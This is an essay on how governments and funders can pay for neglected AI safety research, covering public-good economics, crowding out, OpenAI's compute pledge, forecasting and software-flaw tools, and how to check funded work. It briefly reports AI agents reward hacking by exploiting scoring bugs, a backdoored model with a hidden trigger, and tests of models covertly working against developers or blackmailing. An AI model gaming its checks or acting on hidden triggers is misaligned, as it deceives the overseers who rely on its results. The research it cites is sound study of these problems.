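# Paying for Neglected AI Safety Research and Capabilities

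## Why the market supplies too little safety work

Safety work means research, capabilities or services that reduce the risks of AI. Examples include studying why AI models mislead their users, building tools that find flaws in software before attackers do, and letting outside researchers examine a company's model. Much of this work has to come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, because they have the models, the computer chips and many of the specialists.

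Some safety work pays for itself. A company that sells a coding assistant will lose customers if the assistant deletes their files, so it has reason to prevent that even without a grant. Other safety work is expensive and mostly benefits people outside the company, so a company with investors and rivals will tend to do little of it. Governments and foundations already fund some of the missing work, and lawyers and policy researchers have proposed larger schemes. Whether these payments help depends on why companies neglect the work, and the ideas that explain this are older than AI.

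### Public goods, externalities and spillovers

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the owner can keep out people who do not pay. An hour on an AI chip is both, and ordinary markets handle it well. A *public good* is not rival, and nobody can easily keep users out. Hammond's history of the idea, *The Economist as Social Physician*, credits the textbook wording to the economist Richard Musgrave. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate and a low risk of world war as global examples. Published safety research is also a public good. If a company publishes a method for telling when a model is lying, ten companies can apply it as easily as one, and nobody can withdraw it.

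An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people not involved in the activity that caused it. If a developer sells access to a model and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a cost that neither the developer nor the customer pays. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) bases its case for a tax credit on externalities, arguing that AI companies collect the rewards of powerful systems while everyone would suffer the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a system.

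A *spillover* is the part of a work's value that goes to people who didn't pay for it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would share the results broadly and counted the safety of other companies' models as part of the job. OpenAI would pay for the chips and salaries, and its competitors would get the findings too. The more widely a discovery spreads, the harder it is for the discoverer to capture its value. If a method for detecting when an AI model lies saves the whole industry $100 million, and its inventor can collect only $5 million of that through its own better products, the inventor has no commercial reason to spend more than $5 million looking for it.

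### Findings, capabilities and services

These ideas apply with different force to the different things a payer might buy.

Research findings come closest to a pure public good. A developer can keep a finding secret, but then it protects only that developer's users, so a funder who cares about everyone's safety gets very little for the money.

A safety-relevant capability is something an AI system can do that helps people manage risk, such as forecasting, checking software for flaws or verifying that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Developers can charge for these capabilities, so the market will supply some. But a bank that pays to have its software checked also protects its depositors, and if the checker finds a flaw in a component that thousands of other firms use, those firms benefit too. Neither the depositors nor the other firms pay the developer for these benefits.

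Access for outside researchers is a service that uses up staff time and computing power, and a developer can refuse it to anyone. Other people can share in the resulting knowledge, some of which may embarrass the company that provided the access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months to test, among other things, whether models could covertly work against their developers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but judged that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

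Few real goods are purely public or purely private. When the economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954, critics complained that most of what governments provide, such as roads and hospitals, fits neither type. According to Hammond, Samuelson conceded a year later that many real goods are a mix of the two. Most safety work is also a mix, and how much of it a payer should fund depends on the proportions.

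### Five companies and one stock of research

A small example with invented numbers shows how large the shortfall can be. Five companies develop AI, and each benefits from safety research whoever does it. If the five have bought G units of research between them, that research is worth 4 ln G million dollars to each company, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each further unit is therefore worth less than the one before. Going from 1 unit to 2 is worth $2.8 million to a company, and going from 10 to 11 is worth only $0.4 million. A unit costs $1 million.

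A little more research is worth 4/G per unit to a company, the derivative of 4 ln G. The company keeps buying while 4/G is above the price of 1, so it stops at G = 4. Because G includes every company's purchases, once one company has bought 4 units, a fifth would be worth $0.89 million to each of the others and cost $1 million, so none of them buys it. The companies might instead buy 0.8 units each, but the total would still be 4.

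If the five decide together, another unit benefits all of them at once, so its value is 5 × 4/G = 20/G, and they should continue until G = 20. The public also gains from safer AI. If its benefit is 80 ln G, the value of another unit is 20/G + 80/G = 100/G, and the best amount is 100.

| Who decides | Units of research | Cost | Value to the five companies | Value to the public | Total value less cost |
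|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company alone | 4 | 4 | 27.7 | 110.9 | 134.6 |
| The five together | 20 | 20 | 59.9 | 239.7 | 279.6 |
| Everyone who benefits | 100 | 100 | 92.1 | 368.4 | 360.5 |

*Millions of dollars. Values are measured from a starting point of one unit.*

Samuelson's condition is the general form of this sum. Each buyer of an ordinary good buys until the last unit is worth its price to them, and market demand is the sum of the quantities they buy. With a public good, everyone uses the same units, so we add up the values people place on them instead. The best amount is reached when the values that all beneficiaries place on one more unit add up to its cost. In the example, this means 5 × 4/G + 80/G = 1.

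The table also shows that the five companies would gain from an industry pact to buy 20 units. They would never agree on 100, which would cost them $100 million and be worth only $92.1 million to them, because four-fifths of the benefit lies outside the industry. Even the pact for 20 would be hard to sustain. If each company promised 4 units, one that quietly bought none would save $4 million and lose only $0.89 million in research value. This is *free-riding*, using a good that others pay for.

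If a government paid 20% of the price, the companies would buy until 4/G fell to 0.8, raising the total only from 4 units to 5. It would have to pay 96% to reach 100 by subsidy alone. These figures assume the government knows what safety work is worth to everyone who benefits. Samuelson's main worry was that it would not, because anyone who might have to contribute has a reason to understate how much the good is worth to them. On Hammond's reading of the papers, Samuelson showed that neither markets nor voluntary contributions would produce the right amount, but offered no workable alternative. For AI safety, the public's share of the benefit is larger than the companies' and is probably the hardest part to estimate.

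*Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes* (Bergstrom, 1993) states Samuelson's rule with the condition that taxes do not distort, meaning that people do not work or invest less because of them. Taxes usually do distort, which lowers the best amount of research. If raising each $1 million in tax cost the economy a further $250,000, and tax paid for all the research, the best amount would fall from 100 units to 80, which is still twenty times what the companies buy on their own.

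### Why a discovery pays its discoverer badly

Samuelson's theory covers public goods of any kind. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) focuses on research. It treats invention as the production of information and gives three reasons why private firms would do too little of it.

Research is risky, and nobody will fully insure it, because a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considered this an imperfect remedy.

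The second problem is that the discoverer can keep only part of the value. Using a discovery tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to the next firm. Patents give only limited protection. In Arrow's example, one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, and a second then tests chemically related metals. The second inventor is using the first discovery and should in principle pay for it, but no patent law could track every such use. Selling information directly is also paradoxical, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free.

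The last reason is that information costs almost nothing to reuse. Ideally everyone would get it free, but then nobody would produce it for profit. Any price high enough to reward the inventor keeps some users away. This seems especially bad for safety findings, since those users may be the developers whose models most need the fix.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose results serve mainly as inputs to other research. Much work on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is of this kind. He also found that an inventor's reward can fall short of an invention's value even when a firm can patent and license it freely. The inventor of a modest cost-saving process can collect the whole gain in royalties, but when the saving is large enough to bring prices down, customers keep part of the gain. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets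 are biased against major inventions. A developer selling a very good tool for finding flaws would likewise leave part of the gain with its customers, in addition to the benefit to third parties.

Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, has to finance part of research. He did not claim to know how much it should spend or how to keep the recipients efficient. Reimbursing researchers' costs weakens their incentive to do the work well, while paying only for results puts the risk on them. He suggested that contracts might tie part of the payment to success.

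### What developers spend

The theory predicts a shortfall and says nothing about its size, and the figures on actual spending are poor.

*When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) estimates that the world spends less than $400 million a year on alignment research, broadly defined. Fox started from another researcher's estimate of at most $176 million for philanthropy, industry and academia, added $100 million for government AI safety institutes, and rounded up to allow for error, so nearly a third of the total is margin. He called the figure back-of-the-envelope and said nobody had studied the question rigorously. It equals 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that he reports venture capitalists put into AI start-ups in 2024. The comparison is loose, because venture funding also pays for sales staff and offices, and it leaves out what large companies spend from their own profits.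 Investment in AI has also been growing, and by February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data-centre investment.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say that AI companies invest "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. The range is so wide that it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Both this estimate and Fox's figure come from people arguing for more public money, which is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, though not a reason to dismiss them.

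Counting publications to get around the secrecy probably gives misleading results. The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate the safety share from public output, and a commenter objected that frontier developers rarely publish the research that improves their best models. Since safety papers do come out, a count of papers will tend to overstate the safety share. The poster replied that successful capability results ought to appear after some months' delay. The commenter's point seems stronger, though neither could show how large the bias is.

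Any estimate also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company can record the cost as either safety or product development. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, but these documents are not budgets, and most of these efforts remain voluntary. My reading of the evidence is too rough to pass an audit, but every estimate points in the same direction, and even if they were wrong by a factor of several in Fox's favour, safety would still be a small fraction of the total.

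### OpenAI's 20% promise

One developer, OpenAI, did name a figure in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Compute is computing power, chiefly time on specialised chips, and it is often a developer's scarcest resource. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike were to lead a new Superalignment team, and the company's stated goal was to solve the core technical problem within four years.

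Less than a year later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to 20%. They said it got a much smaller share through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, several because they feared losing their shares in the company. They disagreed about whether the trouble began before or after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which left the team without Sutskever's influence.

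According to one of those sources, nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with the bulk at the end. The published promise covered a share of the compute secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a proportion of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. It also committed the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and OpenAI added that it expected many teams to contribute. OpenAI could use this loose wording to defend itself, but the wording does not explain the refused requests.

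The episode fits Arrow's account because the findings would go to everyone, while the same chips could improve products that only OpenAI would sell. But it is one case, and the boardroom quarrel could explain at least part of it.

### Do customers already pay for safety?

A sceptic can reply that the market supplies more safety research than this suggests. Banks and hospitals do not want to build on a model that invents facts or ignores instructions, so developers compete on reliability and fund research to improve it. There is a good deal of truth in this. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make a system more capable, in which case the developer recovers the cost through the product. They also borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", in which some party may gain so much from a public good that it provides the good whatever others do.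 They are writing about powerful states, but the same logic applies to firms. If one of the five companies valued research at 20 ln G instead of 4 ln G, it would buy 20 units without a pact.

Developers also sometimes accept a *safety tax*, the performance, time or money they give up to make a system safe. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure. It also asked for shared standards so that cautious developers would not fall behind the others.

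Customers, however, pay for protection from harms that they would notice and suffer themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not lose its money, but it has much less reason to pay for research that stops another company's model from helping a stranger attack a power grid. *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a programme page from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, says that commercial incentives for basic safety science exist but are often weaker than those for capabilities and products, especially where the benefits are diffuse or far off. The objection therefore narrows the case for outside payment without removing it, and the payer has to show that a given piece of work is neglected.

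### Who can pay, and what they have to settle

Governments can raise the most money, and they represent the public, which gets most of the benefit in the example. Fox estimates that world spending on alignment research would rise almost tenfold if the 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes each put 1% of their research spending into a common fund. Countries without frontier developers of their own might join in return for access to models. Foundations have less money but more freedom. Schmidt Sciences, for example, funds academic and nonprofit researchers, who it thinks are underused. Companies can also pay, individually or through a jointly funded institute, but an industry that pays only for its own benefit stops at 20 units in the example.

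A funder first has to ask whether the work would happen anyway. In the example, a foundation that bought the first 4 units would achieve nothing, because the companies would cut their own purchases to zero and the total would stay at 4. Economists call this *crowding out*, and they use *additionality* for the share of funded work that would not otherwise have been done. The funder then has to define the work precisely enough to check that it was delivered, which OpenAI's promise of 20% did not do.

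Different forms of payment divide risk differently between payer and developer, which is the problem Arrow raised. *Push funding*, such as a grant, pays for effort in advance. *Pull funding*, such as a prize or a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, pays for results after delivery. A tax credit lowers the cost of research that a company chooses for itself.

Three features of the AI industry complicate the choice. Developers race one another, so paying one may change what the others do. There are few developers, which weakens a buyer's bargaining position. And most governments don't require a licence to build or sell AI, so they can't withhold one from a developer that neglects safety work.

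## Checking whether the work would be done without payment

A payer who wants extra safety work has to compare what happens with the payment to what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. The developer knows more than the payer about its own plans, and if it hopes for a grant, it has a strong incentive to say it won't do the work without one. The payer can still get a rough answer by working through four questions, relying as far as possible on information that doesn't come from the applicant.

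1. Who gains from the work? The list should include the developer, its customers, its rivals and people who have never dealt with any of them.
2. Can the developer charge those people? If most of the gain goes to customers who would notice it, it probably can.
3. Who already does the work? Products on sale, investment in start-ups, job advertisements and things that developers give away are all better evidence than a statement of intent.
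4. How much sooner would payment bring it? For many capabilities the realistic alternative to "now" is "next year" rather than "never".

### When customers bear the cost of accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) addresses the first two questions for the case where the people who gain are business customers. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. In the paper's main model, the provider bears none of that loss directly.

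The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each firm then bargains separately with the provider over the access fee. Next, the firms decide how much further safety training to do with their own data, and finally how much to sell. Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the final stage.

For each unit a firm sells, the part of the accident cost that training can reduce is b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the amount of the firm's own training data and n is the amount of the provider's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with one firm's particular task. β sets how quickly accidents fall as data accumulates, and b is how expensive they are.

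A firm adds data until a little more would cost more than it saves. This sets a target for total safety training, and the firm counts the provider's contribution towards it. Suppose the target is 100. If the provider's training is worth 60 to the firm, the firm adds 40, and if it is worth 70, the firm adds 30. The total exceeds 100 only when the provider's training alone is worth more than 100, and then the firm adds nothing.

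The provider would not invest without the fee. A safer model saves each firm money, and the provider and the firm split that saving according to their bargaining power. But the provider pays the whole cost of the training and collects only part of the saving. Suppose that if the provider spent another $1 million, ten firms would each save $150,000 on their own training, or $1.5 million in total. With flat fees and equal bargaining power, the provider would collect $750,000, so it doesn't do the work, and the industry misses a net gain of $500,000. The firms would be willing to pay as a group, but they bargain one at a time and only after the provider has spent the money, so no single negotiation covers the cost.

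Competition instead pushes the firms toward overinvestment. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from other agencies. That business is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. For example, if ten firms sell products that are halfway to being perfect substitutes, and accident costs halve when the data doubles, Tsoy's formulas put each firm's target at twice the level that would maximise the industry's combined profit. If competition is strong enough and the firms have stopped doing their own training, the provider can also exceed that level, so it won't necessarily underinvest.

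"Too much" here means too much for profit. Tsoy's main measures leave out the harm that accidents do to consumers, and people outside the market don't appear at all.

The model is most useful to a payer for showing where a subsidy goes. As long as the firms are topping up the provider's training, a subsidy to the provider leaves total safety at 100 and saves the firms money. A subsidy to the firms lowers the cost of their own training and raises their target. Paying the provider increases safety only once the provider already does more than the firms' target. A payer who supports "safety training at the developer" without asking what the customers do could easily save the customers money without increasing safety.

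Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and deals with lower-impact errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. This restriction matters because the mechanism depends on firms that pay for accidents and will therefore pay to avoid them. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, a travel agency using the same model would pay for almost none of the damage, and the fee it pays for the model would hardly reflect the risk. So Tsoy's results are a reason to be sceptical about paying for ordinary reliability, but they give almost no information about whether the market will deal with the worst outcomes.

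### Crowding out

The firms that trim their own training when the provider does more are an example of crowding out, and an outside payer can cause it too. The five companies in the earlier example want 4 units of research in total. If a foundation gives them 3, they cut their own purchases from 4 to 1, so the foundation has in effect given them $3 million.

| Units the funder buys | Units the companies buy | Total | Extra units | Additionality |
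|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 96 | 96% |

In this example, small grants do nothing, but large ones work quite well because the companies can't cut their own work below zero. A funder that buys 10 units at a list price of $1 million each pays about $1.67 million for each unit that wouldn't have been done otherwise.

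The theory behind this goes back to *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986), which showed that a small redistribution of wealth among people who contribute to a public good leaves the total amount of the good unchanged. Economists call this neutrality. The same result holds when a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same good, since this only moves their money around. According to the lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), government provision therefore has no effect on the total until it has driven private provision to zero.

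The result depends on assumptions that a payer can check. One is that the money comes from the contributors themselves. Money from outside makes them richer, and they may spend some of what they save on more research. (The five companies don't, because the example makes research worth the same to them however rich they are.)

Another assumption is that contributors care only about the total. The lecture notes give two reasons this may be false. People may get satisfaction from giving, which economists call *warm glow*, or they may benefit more from their own contribution than from someone else's. Both have fairly natural counterparts in AI, since a developer may want credit for its safety research when it recruits staff, and in-house research fits its own models better. If an outside unit were worth only half as much to the companies as one of their own, the foundation's 3 units would make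 them cut 1.5 instead of 3. The total would rise to 5.5, and additionality would be 50%.

Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one, and in the last case a gift reduces the total. Frontier developers are secretive about what they spend and what they expect to gain, so the private-information model seems to fit them better than the textbook one. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality requires contributors to ignore how their own contributions affect prices, which may be a poor assumption for companies as large as the frontier developers. A payer can't work out from theory alone how much a particular developer would cut its own spending, and the measured effects of past grants are a better guide.

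The simplest protection is to pay for something of which the companies currently buy none, since they then have nothing to cut.

### Two lists of helpful capabilities

Two lists from 2025 suggest where to look. The longer one is Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They sort promising applications into three groups:

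- tools that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting, fact-checking and help with philosophical questions;
- tools that help people cooperate, such as automated negotiation, checking compliance with treaties, and monitoring that preserves privacy;
- tools aimed at specific risks, such as automated AI safety research, better information security and screening for dangerous pathogens.

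They warn that some of the tools for cooperation could also help a small group to seize power, or let people make credible threats.

The other list comes from a note by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought. It covers forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, help with trades and agreements, and rapid education for decision-makers. He suggests calling these "artificial wisdom" and proposes that governments pay for them through grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments, or build them directly.

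Both lists rank capabilities by how much they would help, not by how neglected they are. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this. They expect market forces to produce most valuable applications soon after the technology allows, and find it hard to imagine bringing a key one forward by decades. They think paying for the most obviously profitable tools might bring them forward by only weeks or months, but the gain might be many months or even years for tools that pay badly or that few people have thought of.

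If a company would eventually do the work without payment, paying for it is worth only the benefit of having it sooner. Suppose a tool prevents $20 million of damage a month, and a company would release it in a year without help. A payment that brings the release forward by three months is worth $60 million. Crediting the payment with all the damage the tool prevents over five years would give $1.2 billion, which is twenty times too much. If the payment brings the release forward by only one month, it is worth $20 million and should not cost more than that.

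This sum counts every month equally, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's main argument is that some months matter more than others. When AI improves quickly, a few months can separate quite different levels of capability. A short speed-up can also change which of two things arrives first. If defenders get a tool for finding software flaws a month before attackers get an equivalent one, they can fix the worst flaws before those are exploited. If they get it a month after, they may be repairing damage from attacks. The argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but a payer who relies on it should be able to name the dangerous capability and give some reason to think the order is in doubt.

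### Forecasting: listed, then well supplied

AI forecasting is on both lists. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The forecasting tournament had hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Money for AI forecasting was not hard to find. The tournament's human participants shared a $5,000 prize. FutureSearch, the start-up whose system came fifth, had made more than that since June by betting on a prediction market, where it gained 6% on $100,000. A developer at another start-up, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this was one of the best returns in that market's history and not typical. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder says hedge funds are usually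 the quickest buyers. A third company, Mantic, has worked for a large American company and for the British government.

The people who gain from ordinary forecasts include traders, who pay readily, and several companies already serve them. On the fourth question, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. A payer who had funded a specialised system in 2025 would probably have bought a lead of about six months, and might have got that lead without paying.

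Parts of the field could still be a good use of public money. Start-ups proved themselves in tournaments and on shared test questions, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend funding this kind of measurement. Ministers also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a law passes, and they need to know whether the law would be the cause. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Start-ups already offer conditional forecasts, but proof that they work seems to be missing, and the institute is building a test.

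### Software flaws: plenty of finding, little fixing

Information security is on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's list. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software, which is free to use and often maintained by volunteers, and reports the flaws it finds.

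Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard showed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, some without independent review, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a lower count from the security firm VulnCheck, with 217 flaws fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number seems the more accurate count, though it leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners fix privately in their own products.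 It comes to only about one reported flaw in eight. Some of the rest are recent and fixes take time, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 11,813 new findings between early September and early November and only 15 more entries marked as fixed. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data on software flaws, and its count of fixes is probably too low, but the gap between findings and fixes is too wide for that to explain.

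Maintainers also have to work to check the reports they receive. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, went through 34 of the reports that Anthropic had sent him and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Other maintainers have had a better experience. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, who found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better. The free service described in that article, which began in October, sends findings to maintainers without human review, so they have to check the findings themselves.

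The four questions have different answers for different steps of the same job. Anthropic finds flaws for free, and has its own reasons to do so. It sells security tools, and much of its own infrastructure relies on the projects it scanned, according to its May update. Companies that sell software can recover the cost of fixing it, and according to the same update, a release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Maintainers of free software can't charge the people who depend on their fixes. A payer who saw "information security" on a list and funded another flaw-finding tool would have added to a backlog of reports that maintainers already couldn't get through. The same money would probably have done more if it had paid people to confirm reports and write fixes.

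Some money does go to helping maintainers process reports. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic partnered in May with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to do this. A new funder would have to ask the four questions again about this step, and do so soon, because AI systems are starting to propose fixes as well as find flaws.

### Is it worth paying for work that companies nearly want?

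Both cases give some support to the broader objection that most funding for research a developer might have done a few months later replaces the developer's own spending. Public results can also replace spending at every other company.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also warns that the market may already have taken the best opportunities. It adds that automation may make today's expensive work cheap to repeat, and that a change in the technology may make it obsolete, as deep learning did with earlier translation software.

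Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which can be long enough to matter. They also suggest choosing work that the market rewards poorly or that will be slow to automate, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes, and favoring good datasets over tools built around one model. A successful demonstration may also persuade companies to invest more. The first reply is only as strong as the payer's reason for thinking that the next year or two is critical. The advice to choose poorly rewarded work is good, though it largely concedes the objection.

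I think a better reply is that similar-looking work can achieve different things. A company whose model sometimes lies to customers has a reason to stop the lies that customers catch. A researcher with outside money can study why the model lies and whether the company's fix has only taught it to lie less obviously. A funder who relies on this reply has to specify the difference in the contract, because "research on honesty" would cover both kinds of work.

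Some critics argue that safety work can be useless even when nobody would have done it without payment. They say visible failures push companies and governments to take risks seriously, so preventing small failures removes some of that pressure. This could be true, but it depends on the failures staying small and governments responding well, and I don't know of good evidence for either. The argument is a weak reason to leave a known fault unfixed. It does count slightly in favour of work that has no effect on everyday failures, such as tools for verifying treaties. These tools also have few customers until governments have a treaty to verify.

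## Defining the work so that payment can be checked

A payer who has found neglected work still has to describe it precisely enough that both sides can tell whether the developer delivered it. This is harder for AI safety than for most purchases, because ordinary product improvement can look like safety work. Larger models usually make fewer factual mistakes and answer moral questions more sensibly. Companies want larger models anyway, so a contract that rewards either improvement buys nothing extra.

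Payment can go to the wrong work without anyone lying. A research team that needs money can describe its existing plans in safety terms, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names grant applications as one source of the practice of presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety. A payer who fears that AI is advancing too quickly may therefore fund work that speeds it up. Tax credits invite the same relabelling, which is why they need legal definitions of qualifying research. A developer can also raise the number that triggers payment without improving what the number is meant to measure. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

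### How closely safety scores follow general ability

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. This sum, which they called a model's capabilities score, captured about 71% of the variation. They reversed the safety tests' scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and compared the rankings with a Spearman correlation, which is 100% when two rankings match, 0% when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other.

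| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats social groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
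| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so paying for a higher ETHICS score would have been close to paying for a bigger model. About half of the safety tests had this problem. On some others, more capable models did worse.

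The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the choice of property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while the root-mean-square calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. A payer who compared models by Brier score would mostly have rewarded accuracy rather than calibration.

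Those models are far weaker than today's, so the percentages don't carry over. Later tests try to separate safety from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty apart from factual knowledge. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether models choose harmful actions, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, the −0.44 correlation weakened to −0.16, though the change was within the margin of error. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests (−0.64 across seven models) disappeared across 18. On one test, in which a model labels records of agents'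 behaviour as safe or unsafe, always answering "unsafe" earned a higher headline score than five of the 21 models did. A payer should therefore measure the correlation again on as many current models as possible before tying money to a score.

### Matching the judge to the work

Payers can avoid some of these problems by choosing work that is easy to check. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney rates devices for verifying how people use AI chips as the most promising work for prizes, considers alignment much harder to specify, and thinks policy work is probably a poor fit. The table below extends that comparison, listing the easiest work to check first.

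| Work | Suitable judge | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A hardware device, such as one that lets chips run finished AI models but not train new ones | A written specification, plus engineers who try to defeat the device | The specification misses a kind of attack |
| A machine-checked proof about a program | A specification of the statement to prove, and software that checks each step | The proof is correct but the statement is the wrong one |
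| A test score | Adversarial testing by people the developer doesn't pay | The developer games the test |
| A research finding | An expert panel, and other teams that repeat the experiment | The panel rewards work that looks good |
| Policy advice | Judgement years later | Nobody knows what would have happened without the advice |

Proof-checking software leaves less room for dispute than any laboratory test. The device still comes first because a payer can install it and see whether it does what they need, while a proof establishes only the statement as written.

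Careful design can make work easier to check. Delaney describes a $50,000 contest, run by the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, to find the hidden trigger in a model that the firm had tampered with. Judging an explanation of a model's inner workings normally takes expertise, but here the organisers already knew the answer.

Adversarial testing can also produce a number that is easy to understand. The research organisation FAR.AI ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with a chemical, biological or cyber attack (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Rival companies can also act as testers. OpenAI reported that in 2025 it and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's public models. Rivals have the skill and a motive to find faults, but if they test each other repeatedly, they also have a motive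 to be lenient.

A comment under Delaney's post proposes a $1 billion fund for work that nobody can judge yet. Ten successive juries would judge each year's contributions, after delays of one to ten years. Later juries would know more, but most researchers need a salary in the meantime.

### A contract for less cheating

Test scores are in the middle of the table, and most proposals to pay developers for results will involve them. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, sometimes exploit a flaw in the check instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code and, when asked, showed that they knew this was not what the user wanted.

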